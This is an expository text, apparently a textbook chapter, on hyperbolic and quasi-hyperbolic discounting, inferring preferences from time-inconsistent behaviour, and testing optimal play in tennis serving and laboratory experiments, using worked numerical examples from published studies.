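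*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1. A member can exercise, for a reward of −16, and enjoy the benefits one period later, for a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0, with or without a membership, and ends the episode. The agent weights a reward $t$ periods away by $1/(1+t)$. This is hyperbolic discounting, whose general form is $1/(1+kt)$, with a larger $k$ for a more impatient agent.

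At the start, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is worth

$$-1-\tfrac12\cdot16+\tfrac13\cdot30=1$$

Going home at once is worth 0, so the plan looks good. One period later the agent owns a membership, and exercising is worth $-16+\tfrac12\cdot30=-1$, while going home is still worth 0. The agent now prefers to go home, although nothing unexpected has happened, because the exercise is now immediate. Its weight has doubled from $\tfrac12$ to 1, while the weight of the benefits has risen only from $\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac12$. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

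### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

"The optimal policy" has no single meaning when an agent's preferences are time-inconsistent. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of agent. A resolute agent makes the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would later prefer something else. A naive agent makes a new best plan in every state and takes the first step, without noticing that it may abandon the rest. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction.

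| Agent | At the start | As a member | Total, judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | buys | exercises | 1 |
| Naive | buys | goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | goes home | would go home | 0 |

Under exponential discounting, all three do the same thing, and it is the ordinary optimal policy.

A resolute agent has to remember when it made its plan. Suppose it can take a reward of 2 at once or a reward of 3 one period later. If it faces this choice at the start, the rewards are worth 2 and 1.5, and it takes the 2. If it reaches the same choice two periods into its plan, they are worth $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac34$, and it waits for the 3. Its action depends on the date as well as the situation, so a rule based only on the situation cannot describe it.

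### Where Bellman's derivation breaks

The derivation of Bellman's equation began by splitting a discounted total into today's cost and $\gamma$ times tomorrow's total. The same split for the gym gives

$$-1+\tfrac12\,\big[-16+\tfrac23\cdot30\big]=1$$

The bracket equals 4. Bellman's argument requires it to equal the value that tomorrow's agent puts on exercising, which is −1. The two values differ because today's plan gives the benefits two thirds of the weight of the exercise, while tomorrow's agent gives them only half. The action that tomorrow's agent judges best is therefore not part of today's best plan.

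The two judgements agree for all possible rewards only if each weight is the same multiple $\gamma$ of the weight one delay earlier. The weights are then $1,\gamma,\gamma^2$ and so on, which is exponential discounting. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved this for a person who spreads consumption over time and called it the harmony case. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years has not changed.

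Strotz's result assumes that the weights depend only on the delay, but they can also depend on the calendar date. His example is champagne on one's birthday, which may matter more than the same champagne on another day, however far away the birthday is. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow an agent to have a different list of weights at every age. They prove that its plans never change, in any environment, if and only if each list is a multiple of the first for all the dates that remain. This condition is necessary because otherwise the ratio of the weights on some two dates changes as the agent ages. If the agent is indifferent today between a reward at the earlier date and another at the later date, it will no longer be indifferent when it reconsiders after the ratio has changed. A small adjustment to the sizes of the rewards then makes it prefer one today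 and the other when it reconsiders.

A factory owner who cares equally about every period up to a closing date, and not at all about later ones, is therefore consistent without discounting exponentially. For weights $w_t$ that belong to dates, a Bellman equation still holds, as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) points out. The value function then depends on the date, and the ratio $w_{t+1}/w_t$ replaces $\gamma$:

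$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\frac{w_{t+1}}{w_t}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

### A game among successive selves

A sophisticated agent can still work backwards by treating each future self as a separate player. In the gym example, the last self to choose is the member, who goes home. The self at the start takes this as given, so buying is worth −1 and going home without buying is worth 0.

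The calculation is simplest for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives future rewards the weights $\beta\gamma,\beta\gamma^2,\beta\gamma^3$ and so on. The present-bias factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate. Two equations then take the place of Bellman's one:

$$a^*(s)=\arg\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\beta\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)L(s')\Big]$$

$$L(s)=r(s,a^*(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a^*(s))\,L(s')$$

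The first equation gives the action that the self in state $s$ will choose. The second gives the value $L$ of that state to earlier selves, who discount exponentially between any two future periods. With $\beta=1$, the two equations reduce to Bellman's. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, exercising is worth $-16+0.45\cdot30=-2.5$ to a member, who therefore goes home. $L$ is then 0 for a member, so buying a membership is worth −1. If an earlier self could make the member exercise, buying would be worth 3.95 to that self.

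$L$ contains no maximum because it evaluates an action that a different self chose. An extra option can therefore make a sophisticated agent worse off, which never happens to an agent who follows Bellman's equation. Suppose the gym offers a contract with a penalty of 2 for members who don't exercise. With this penalty, a member with the original hyperbolic weights prefers exercising at −1 to going home at −2. The sophisticated agent knows it will exercise, so buying is worth 1. It would pay up to 1 more for this contract, although it will never pay the penalty. Strotz called this precommitment and opened his paper with Odysseus's order to tie him to the mast. An agent that cannot bind itself has to choose the best plan among those it will actually follow.

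Ties are harmless under Bellman's equation, but they matter here. Suppose a later self is indifferent between 1 now and 2 one period later. A self one period earlier values these at $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac23$. How the later self breaks the tie can determine whether the earlier self wants to reach that choice, so two sophisticated agents with the same preferences may behave differently.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a naive agent does as badly as possible. The agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac34$ and so on. It cares equally about this step and the next and ignores everything later. At every step, it prefers to collect the slightly larger reward at the next step, so it waits forever and gets nothing. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences collects only if its next self would wait. Either its selves at odd-numbered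 steps would collect, and it gets $\tfrac12$ immediately, or its selves at even-numbered steps would, and it gets $\tfrac23$ one step later.

In another example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can set off for a prize of 100 that is 29 steps away, or take a treat worth 1 and have a 99% chance of facing the same choice two steps later. Under hyperbolic weights, going for the prize now is worth 3.33, always taking the treat is worth 3.01, and taking one treat before going for the prize is worth about 4.1. So an agent that always went for the prize would want to take a treat first, and one that never did would want to go for it. A sophisticated policy without memory must therefore involve chance. Skalse and Abate conclude that this holds for every sophisticated policy, but an agent that counts its opportunities and goes for the prize at every 34th never wants to deviate. Taking up to 33 treats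 before the prize is worth more than going now. If the agent took the treat at the 34th opportunity, it would take 34 treats before the prize, which is worth slightly less, at 3.326.

### What an observer would make of it

Suppose an observer knows the gym rewards, sees someone buy a membership and then go home, and assumes exponential discounting. Buying and going home is worth −1 for every discount factor, and going home at once is worth 0, so no value of $\gamma$ explains the behaviour and the observer has to change the rewards. The natural change is to add a reward of at least 1 for owning a membership. If the reward is exactly 1, $\gamma$ must also be at most $8/15$, or about 0.53, because a more patient member would exercise. The new rewards fit the behaviour perfectly, but they imply that the person would still buy a membership if the gym removed all its equipment, whereas a naive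 agent with the true rewards would not.

Exponential discounting fits the other two agents without modification. The sophisticated agent goes home in both states, like an exponential discounter with $\gamma$ below 0.53. The resolute agent behaves like one with $\gamma$ above 0.59. An observer who mistook the sophisticated agent for an impatient exponential discounter would wrongly predict that it would refuse the contract with the penalty.

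### When the rewards are unknown

Observers usually have to infer the rewards too. Skalse and Abate ask what an observer could learn about them with unlimited data and the right behavioural model, including the right discount weights. They study softmax versions of the naive and sophisticated agents in episodic environments, which are certain to end within a fixed number of steps. This restriction avoids infinite totals, which could otherwise arise because the hyperbolic weights $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ add up to infinity.

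For both agents, the policy determines the reward only up to a counterpart of reward shaping, which shifts all the agent's Q-values in a state by the same amount. Two theorems describe how this affects finding the optimal policy under an exponential discount factor $\gamma$.

The first theorem covers every episodic environment in which the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state other than the end. If the agent's weight for a delay of one period differs from $\gamma$, then for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under $\gamma$. The second theorem covers agents whose weight for one period equals $\gamma$ but whose weight for some longer delay differs from the exponential one. If an environment with the given number of states allows a delay of that length, the same ambiguity arises in at least one such environment,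 though not necessarily in all.

The gym shows how the first theorem works. Add 12 to the reward for buying, and subtract 24 from both of a member's options.

| | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1 | 11 |
| Exercise | −16 | −40 |
| Go home as a member | 0 | −24 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |

The hyperbolic agent gives half weight to the next period, so the 12 and the 24 cancel at the start. For a member, both options fall by the same amount. Every choice probability therefore stays the same. But at $\gamma=0.9$, buying and exercising is worth 8.9 under the true reward and −0.7 under the alternative, so an adviser using the true reward would recommend the gym, and one using the alternative would recommend going home.

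The observer can avoid this ambiguity for an exponential discounter by using the agent's own discount factor. A hyperbolic agent has no exponential discount factor, so any advice based on consistent exponential discounting has to replace the agent's discount function with a different one.

The theorems place no restrictions on the reward, so outside knowledge can help. If the observer knows that going home is worth 0 to members and non-members alike, the alternative in the table is impossible. If the observer also knows the price of a membership, a naive softmax agent reveals everything else. With a noise scale of 1, its log odds of exercising as a member are −1, and its log odds of buying at the start are 1:

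$$e+\tfrac12b=-1,\qquad -1+\tfrac12e+\tfrac13b=1$$

The only solution is an exercise reward $e$ of −16 and a benefit $b$ of 30. The naive agent weighs the same two rewards at different delays, so its inconsistency gives the observer a second equation. A sophisticated agent expects to go home even if it buys a membership, so the observer learns nothing about the value of exercising from its decision to buy and has only the first equation.

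### Doughnuts and a vegetarian cafe

An observer may also be unsure what the agent believes and whether it is naive or sophisticated. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer all of these together. Their agents walk through a grid of streets to find lunch. Alice passes up the nearest doughnut shop and heads for a vegetarian cafe, but eats at a second, identical doughnut shop on the way. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the second shop. Neither route is optimal for an exponential discounter who knows the streets and cares only about food, because each agent could have had the same meal sooner.

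Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 and lunch at the cafe is worth 11, and a reward $t$ steps away has the hyperbolic weight $1/(1+t)$. The first doughnut shop is three steps away, the second four and the cafe five. At the start, the cafe is worth $11/6$, or 1.83, and the nearest doughnut 1.5, so Alice sets off for the cafe. On the way she reaches the door of the second shop, where a doughnut is worth 6 and the cafe only 5.5, so she goes in. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a six-step detour to the cafe, which is still worth 1.57 at the start. An observer who knows that Alice is naive, and knows the weights and the value of a doughnut, can infer from her route that the cafe is worth between 9 and 12 to her. Below 9 she would have gone to the first shop, and above 12 she would have walked past the second.

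The model of Evans and colleagues tracks how far in the future each choice lies. When a naive agent imagines a choice $d$ steps ahead, it assumes that its later self will discount as if the choice were still $d$ steps away. A sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, because its later self will face the choice immediately. Choices follow a softmax rule. The method starts with many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and kinds of agent, all equally likely, and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after each observed route. Alice's route then implies either that she is naive or that her choices are very noisy. If the method allows for Beth not knowing that a noodle shop on her route is closed, she might also have been heading there.

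Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people were told that the agent knew the streets and had gone to the cafe twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people were not told this and wrote their own explanations. They proposed false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked those explanations higher. For example, one person suggested that Alice did not know about the nearer shop.

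The third experiment tested whether the agent's most frequent choice is the one it prefers. An agent chose doughnuts twice and once took Beth's detour to the cafe. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues count this as a majority agreeing with the model, but their margin of error of 7 points includes an even split. The result shows that many people do not simply count choices, but it cannot show that the model recovers real preferences, because the agents were drawings on a map. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgement.

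### Present bias or impatience

Real choices are harder to interpret, because an observer has to separate $\beta$ from $\gamma$. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Jaap Abbring, Øystein Daljord and Fedor Iskhakov, examines this problem for sophisticated agents with softmax choices. Without restrictions on payoffs, every pair of values fits any choice probabilities, as every $\gamma$ did for the Iowa farmers. Two exclusion restrictions, each like the one in the subsidy example, usually leave only a finite number of pairs.

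In practice the estimates are still poor. An agent in the next-to-last period gives the final period a weight of $\beta\gamma$, so its choices reveal only the product. One period earlier, the agent gives the final period a weight of $\beta\gamma^2$, and the two factors can be estimated separately only from the difference between these weights. The three economists simulated a million agents over three periods with $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.5$. Across 100 such data sets, the estimates of each factor varied widely, but their product stayed close to 0.4. When they fitted an exponential model to the same kind of data, they estimated a discount factor of 0.40 and found no sign of present bias. They also studied margarine purchases, but the published version leaves out the estimates because the surviving authors can't access the data.

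People who pay parking fines on the last possible day may be present-biased, but a consistent person may also wait, in the hope that tomorrow will be more convenient. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, assume that the net benefit of doing the task varies at random from day to day, with the same distribution every day, which the observer does not know. They prove that, by choosing a suitable distribution, the observer can fit any $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to any record in which the chance of completing the task never falls as the deadline approaches. This holds whether the agent is sophisticated or fully naive.

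An observer who assumes a convenient distribution can infer present bias where there is none. In one of their examples, the agent is consistent, with $\beta=\gamma=1$, and has five periods to complete a task whose net benefit follows a uniform distribution. The observer knows the exact completion probabilities, the discount factor, and the mean and variance of the benefit. If the observer assumes a normal distribution, the best estimate of $\beta$ is about 0.82. With an extreme-value distribution, the kind Rust used for Zurcher's unseen costs, it is about 0.56.

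Heidhues and Strack consider an observer who also learns, every day, how much a sophisticated person values being able to put the task off. In their example, five days of this data tell the observer almost nothing about $\beta$. Twenty days are enough to estimate it closely, but only if $\gamma$ is already known. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov suggest looking instead for people who pay to restrict their own future options, as the sophisticated gym member would.

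### Do people discount hyperbolically?

The classic evidence comes from questions like one the economist Richard Thaler used in 1981. Many people prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. Many would also take \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, but \$110 in 31 days over \$100 in 30. Hyperbolic weights $1/(1+t)$, with $t$ in days, value the two dollar options at 100 and 55 in the first choice, and at 3.2 and 3.4 in the second. An exponential discounter compares 100 with $110\gamma$ both times, so the two answers should match.

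Answers given on a single day do not prove that anyone will change a plan. *Time Preferences*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, describes a test in which people choose between a salad and a burger for today's lunch and for lunch next Wednesday. Someone who picks the burger for today and the salad for Wednesday may simply be hungrier today. Their choice would then depend on the date rather than the delay, a distinction Strotz drew. A stricter test would be to ask the same person again on Wednesday whether they still want the salad.

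Experiments with money have made the evidence for present bias less clear. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela report in *How Soon is Now* that several studies find little or no present bias for money once they account for extra money mattering less to people who already have more, and make early and late payments equally easy to collect. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that many of these experiments may not have offered a truly immediate option, because the experimenters slightly delayed even the earlier payment to make the two equally convenient. Reddinger (2025) offered choices with immediate and certain consequences, and found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain. An experiment can therefore underestimate present bias if its "immediate" reward is slightly late or uncertain.

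Even clear preference reversals have more than one explanation. Gul and Pesendorfer explain them by assuming that a person's preferences stay consistent over time but that resisting temptation is unpleasant. Such a gym member may exercise but suffer from knowing they could go home, and would pay for a contract that removed the temptation. Paying to restrict one's options is therefore evidence against the standard exponential model, but it doesn't show that the person's preferences will change.

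Time inconsistency need not be a mistake either. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a truly forward-looking person must be time-inconsistent, because they care about their overall well-being in every future period, which itself includes looking forward to later periods. For example, if well-being today is today's reward plus $\alpha$ times tomorrow's well-being, $\alpha^2$ times the next day's, and so on, then tomorrow's reward has a weight of $\alpha$. The reward on the day after counts once directly and once through tomorrow's well-being, for a total of $2\alpha^2$, and the next has a weight of $4\alpha^3$. These are the quasi-hyperbolic weights with $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $\gamma=2\alpha$. An observer who removed this person's present bias as an error would remove part of what the person cares about.

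## Tennis serves and laboratory choices: testing optimality when the payoff is known

Whether a person's present bias is a mistake depends on what the person wants, and most records of behaviour do not show that. But some activities have a stated goal. A tennis player is trying to win, and the subject of a paid experiment is presumably trying to earn money. An observer can then work out the best policy for that goal and test whether people follow it, instead of assuming that they do.

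### Serving as a dynamic program

One player serves throughout a game of tennis, and needs at least four points, and at least two more than the receiver, to win it. On each point, the server has two attempts to land the ball in the service box. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), including John Rust, who had studied Zurcher's engines, examined whether servers aim to the receiver's left, to the receiver's right, or at the body. They used an online database in which volunteers chart matches serve by serve, and concentrated on hard-court matches between six former world number ones, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic.

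The state consists of the score, whether this is the first or second attempt, and the directions of the last two first serves. The researchers include past directions because repeating a serve may make it more accurate, or easier to return, an effect they call muscle memory. There are 298 states. The only reward is 1 for winning the game, and the server has no reason to discount it, because a game lasts only minutes.

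Let $\ell_d$ be the chance that a serve in direction $d$ lands in, and $q_d$ the chance that the server then wins the point. Let $W_+$ and $W_-$ be the chances of winning the game after winning or losing this point. Bellman's equation for the first and second serve is then

$$W_1=\max_d\big\{\ell_d\,[q_dW_++(1-q_d)W_-]+(1-\ell_d)\,W_2\big\}$$

$$W_2=\max_d\big\{\ell_d\,[q_dW_++(1-q_d)W_-]+(1-\ell_d)\,W_-\big\}$$

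where all the terms can vary with the state. A missed first serve only leads to a second one, while a missed second serve loses the point. That is why servers take more risks with the first.

Most of the game can be solved backwards from its last points. The exception is deuce, a tied score to which the players can return any number of times. If the server wins each point with probability $p$, the chance $D$ of winning from deuce satisfies $D=p^2+2p(1-p)D$, because the server wins the game by winning the next two points, and the score returns to deuce if each player wins one. With $p=0.65$, $D$ is 0.775.

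Tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 50% of points wins 50% of games, but one who wins 55% of points wins 62.3% of games. Anderson and colleagues argue that this makes serving errors easier to detect in games than in points. However, the scoring system also magnifies the error in estimating $p$, the server's chance of winning a point, by about the same factor, so magnification alone doesn't make a test more powerful.

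### Why every direction should win equally often

A server who always aims at the receiver's weaker side soon becomes predictable. Suppose the server wins 50% of points when the receiver guesses the side correctly. When the receiver guesses wrong, the server wins 70% of points on serves to the forehand and 80% on serves to the backhand, which is weaker. If the receiver expects a serve to the backhand 60% of the time, serves to the forehand win $0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.7$, or 62%, and serves to the backhand win $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.8$, also 62%. The receiver protects the weaker side just enough to remove the advantage of attacking it. The server aims at the forehand 60% of the time, so the receiver cannot gain by guessing differently.

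This is a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomise and neither can do better by changing strategy. If the receiver expected a backhand serve only half the time, forehand serves would win 60% and backhand serves 65%, and the server would do better aiming at the backhand until the receiver noticed. Unequal winning rates therefore suggest that the server is missing an opportunity, and an observer can look for them without knowing what either player believes.

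The economists Mark Walker and John Wooders looked for such differences in 2001 and could not reject equal winning rates. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's winning rates fit the theory very closely. Anderson and colleagues, by contrast, rejected the hypothesis that all directions give an equal chance of winning the point in every state for nine of their ten pairings of server and receiver.

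Anderson and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to muscle memory, which the earlier studies left out. When they also leave it out, they reject equality for only two of the ten pairings. Past serves help predict where nine of the ten servers aim next, but there is little sign that they affect whether a serve succeeds. The effect on success is not significant for eight pairings, and the p-values for the other two are 0.048 and 0.049. Anderson and colleagues suggest that receivers shift position and cancel the effect. If receivers do this, success does not depend on past serves, and the appropriate test is the simpler one, which does not reject equality for most pairings.

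The test that covers all 298 states of the game at once gives p-values near zero for every pairing, but Anderson and colleagues distrust it because such statistics tend to grow with the number of conditions tested. A smaller test at six scores rejects equality for six pairings. Some of these servers probably favour the wrong directions in some situations, though the evidence is weaker than the smallest p-values suggest.

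### How much better could they serve?

Anderson and colleagues estimated the success rate of each kind of serve, then solved Bellman's equation for the best strategy against each receiver. They also calculated two short-sighted strategies. One maximises the chance of winning the point with the current serve, ignoring the second attempt, while the other maximises the chance of winning the current point, ignoring the rest of the game. The table shows the estimated share of service games won.

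| Strategy | Federer to Djokovic | Nadal to Djokovic | Average of ten pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual serves | 81.8% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Best for each serve | 82.3% | 85.5% | 87.6% |
| Best for each point | 87.0% | 91.6% | 90.0% |
| Best for the game | 87.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |

On these estimates, a server who knew the success rates and thought only about the current serve would gain seven of the ten available percentage points, so the servers' problem is not a lack of foresight. Planning beyond the current point adds less than half a percentage point, which makes sense because, without muscle memory, the way to win the game is to play each point as well as possible.

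The optimal strategies are easy to describe. Djokovic, for example, should generally aim his first serves at Nadal's backhand and his second serves wide. Nadal would eventually notice and adapt, so the calculated gains apply only to a temporary change. Anderson and colleagues don't advise players to adopt these strategies, and say the ultimate test would be a field experiment.

The estimated gains are probably too large, even as temporary gains, because the strategy is to serve in whichever direction looks best in noisy data. Suppose a server wins exactly 65% of points in each of three directions, and we estimate each rate from 100 serves. The highest of the three estimates will be about 69% on average. A server who won 69% of points would win 89% of games instead of 83%, so using the highest estimate would show a gain of about six percentage points when there is none. Federer's estimated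 gain against Djokovic is about the same size, at 5.9 percentage points.

To check for this, Anderson and colleagues drew 500 sets of success rates at random around their estimates and found that the calculated strategies still did better. But in the example, draws centred on the estimate of 69% would preserve the false advantage on average. Their test of the gain has the same flaw. It assumes that the difference between the best strategy and the actual one would average zero if winning rates were equal, but even then the best of several noisy estimates exceeds their average. They extended this test to 99 combinations of players and court surfaces and rejected optimal serving in every one, which is weaker evidence if the test is biased towards rejection. Choosing a strategy from half of the matches and scoring it on the other half would give a fairer estimate of the gain.

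### Wrong about the odds, or fond of rallies

To explain the errors, Anderson and colleagues fitted models in which each server chooses well given his own beliefs about which serves succeed, apart from small random shocks. The three models assume that he plans for the whole game, the point, or only the current serve. The whole-game model fit best for only one pairing, the point model for four, and the serve model for three. A purely statistical description fit better than all three models for the remaining two.

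The estimated shocks are tiny. A server who mixes directions with almost no random shocks must believe that the directions are almost equally good, and the estimated beliefs reflect this. In the models where servers plan for the whole game, these beliefs are implausibly pessimistic. Nadal would have to expect to win 64% of his service games against Federer, when he actually won 79%, a gap he could hardly have missed. The short-sighted models instead imply realistic overall winning rates, with the servers' errors confined to how they compare directions. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers optimise competently but have mistaken beliefs.

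No one asked the players what they believed, though. The models' estimates of those beliefs depend on the assumption that the players' choices are nearly optimal given the beliefs, so they cannot show that the players optimise. Even if a server chose directions by habit, fitting the models would produce beliefs that justified the habit.

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used data from the same charting project to study how much risk servers take, and proposed that their payoff depends on how they win as well as whether they win. In this model, players know their chances and optimise perfectly, but may value a point won in a rally more than one won outright with the serve. The estimated preference favours rallies for 119 of 151 players, significantly so for 76. Players with this preference serve too cautiously to maximise their chance of winning, especially on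 second serves. Dupuy calculates that removing the preference would raise the share of service points won by 0.4 percentage points and the chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points, which would have been worth \$33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

A small example shows how this works. Let the server choose the probability $x$ that a serve lands in. A safer serve is easier to return, so once it is in, the server wins outright with probability $0.4-0.35x^2$. The server also wins in a rally with probability 0.4. Writing $y(x)=0.8-0.35x^2$ for the sum, the chance of winning the point is

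$$x_1y(x_1)+(1-x_1)\,x_2y(x_2)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ belong to the first and second serves. A server who only wants to win lands 56% of first serves and 87% of second serves, and wins 59.1% of points. If a point won in a rally is worth 1.5 times as much to the server as one won outright, the best choices are 58% and 98%, and the server wins 58.7%.

Suppose another server cares only about winning but wrongly believes that the chance of winning in a rally is 0.6 instead of 0.4. Since $1.5\times0.4=0.6$, this server makes exactly the same choices as the one with a taste for rallies. No record of serves could distinguish the mistaken belief from the taste, and this difficulty is general.

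Dupuy supports the second explanation with evidence from outside the matches. Players often say they want to enjoy themselves on court. Top players also spend about 90% of their training time on baseline rallies, although servers win roughly 45% of their points with unreturned serves. The training time is weak evidence, because players need rallies for the games in which they receive, and may have more to gain from practising rallies than serves.

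### Paying people to solve a problem

In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the payoffs, explain the odds and leave out the opponent. Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004) gave subjects a difficult decision problem with several periods and random outcomes, and had them practise before playing for money. The researchers used a Bayesian method to infer from the choices how many decision rules the subjects followed and what those rules were, rather than assuming that everyone followed the same rule with different amounts of noise.

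They found three types of subject, called "Near Rational", "Fatalist" and "Confused". The types that did best in the practice rounds also tended to do best in the paid rounds, so the differences in paid performance were not just luck.

The factory owner with the worn machine shows why the types matter. At the original prices, the optimal owner replaces the machine and pays 30.34 in total. An owner who acts as if today's choice had no effect on the future compares a running cost of 4 with a replacement cost of 8, never replaces the machine and pays 40. An owner who tosses a coin to decide whether to replace a worn machine pays 33. In this problem, the confused owner pays much less than the fatalistic one because a coin toss soon leads to a replacement.

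Suppose an observer sees equal numbers of these three types of owner, each with a newly worn machine. Half of the machines will be replaced. An observer who assumes a single softmax policy would infer that the owners consider the two actions equally costly, which describes neither the near-rational owner nor the fatalist. The observer can recognise the fatalist's choice as an error only because they know the prices.

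### Looking a few moves ahead

Some people plan ahead, but only to a limited extent. In an experiment published in 2015 by the psychiatrist Quentin Huys and colleagues, people planned sequences of moves that each brought a known gain or loss. They divided long problems into shorter ones in a way that saved nearly as much calculation as possible. But they also tended to stop considering a path once it led to a large loss, even when better outcomes followed.

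Suppose one path loses 14 and then gains 20, while another loses 2 twice. The first path nets 6 and the second nets −4, but someone who stops considering the first path at the loss of 14 will take the second. An observer who assumes that this person considered both paths to the end would conclude that they dislike losing 14 far more than the amount justifies.

Planning depth also varies with experience. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players need four in a row on a 36-square board. They fitted a model that searches ahead from promising moves, drops unpromising ones and sometimes overlooks features of the board. Stronger players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on mobile phones.

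A short planning horizon can look like impatience. Consider a factory owner with $\gamma=0.9$ who looks only two periods ahead. Running a worn machine at a cost of $c$ per period costs $c+0.9c$. Replacing it costs only $R$, because a good machine costs nothing to run in the following period. The owner therefore replaces it when $R$ is at most $1.9c$. An owner with an unlimited horizon replaces it when $R/c$ is at most $(2+\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is also 1.9 if $\gamma$ is about 0.62. These two owners make the same choices at every pair of prices, so an observer cannot tell them apart by varying the prices.

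A different machine can. If a good machine wears out with probability $m$ each period instead of one half, the limit for the unlimited planner becomes

$$\frac Rc\;\le\;\frac{1+\gamma m}{1-\gamma+\gamma m}$$

When $m$ is 0.1, the impatient owner with $\gamma=0.62$ will pay up to $2.4c$ for the sturdier machine. The short-sighted planner will still pay only $1.9c$, because the machine's extra years come after the second period. An experimenter can make this change and watch what happens, which isn't possible with only the records of the old machine.

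### Behaving as if

In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman offered economists a defence against evidence of this kind. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, though he doesn't. We can predict his shots by solving the equations, because he would not be an expert if he regularly missed. Firms may likewise behave as if they maximised profits, because those that stray too far from doing so tend to go out of business. On this view, it doesn't matter whether Zurcher or a bus company ever solved Bellman's equation, as long as the equation predicts what they do.

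The argument depends on a process that corrects mistakes, such as practice or competition, and that process depends on feedback. Top tennis players have plenty of practice and strong incentives, but they get little feedback about serve directions. If one direction wins 69% of points and another 65%, a player would need about 1,100 serves in each direction before the expected difference was twice its standard error. The hard-court data that Anderson and colleagues used contain between 1,050 and 2,372 serves in total for each pairing, spread over many years. A player could miss an advantage of this size throughout his career, although coaches and statisticians who pool results from several opponents might find it.

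The best evidence for the as-if defence comes from predictions of how people respond to a new policy. In 1997 Mexico began a programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. The payments rose with the child's grade and, together with the programme's other benefits, came to about a quarter of an average family's income. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it early and 186 to wait.

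Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, estimated a model in which parents decide when to have children and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. They used only families who were not receiving the subsidy, either because they lived in the waiting villages or because the programme had not yet begun in the other villages. They then predicted the effect of the subsidy and compared the prediction with the experimental results.

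Nobody in the estimation data had received a school subsidy, but the children could earn wages, which are part of the cost of going to school. Take a family with an income of 100 whose child could earn 40. With a subsidy of 25, the family has 125 if the child goes to school and 140 if the child works. A family with an income of 125 and no subsidy, whose child could earn 15, has the same choice. If only the money matters and the families are otherwise alike, the second family's behaviour predicts the first's.

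Todd and Wolpin report that the predictions track the experimental results closely. Predicting experimental results is a much harder test than fitting past data, because researchers often adjust a model until it fits the data they have. Results from earlier tests were mixed. Todd and Wolpin note that a model of young men's careers forecast white-collar employment better than a simpler statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse. A dynamic model of retirement was also better than a statistical one at predicting how a firm's workers would respond to a one-time retirement bonus.

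The Mexican result supports using such a model to predict responses to a subsidy. It is weaker evidence that parents plan as Bellman's equation requires. The subsidy changes the payoff from attending school this year, so even parents who looked no further ahead would respond to it. Payments also rise with the grade, which gives a patient family a reason to keep a younger child in school now, and foresight matters more for that response.

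The prediction also depends on treating subsidies and wages as the same kind of money. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, note that extra income may be worth more or less to a family when a child is in school. They therefore let the subsidy and the wage have separate effects, which requires data from families who received the subsidy. Because these data are used to estimate the model, they no longer provide an independent test of it. Attanasio and colleagues also found that the programme raised children's wages in the villages that received it, because fewer children were available for work. A model that treats wages as fixed leaves out this effect, even if it describes each family well.

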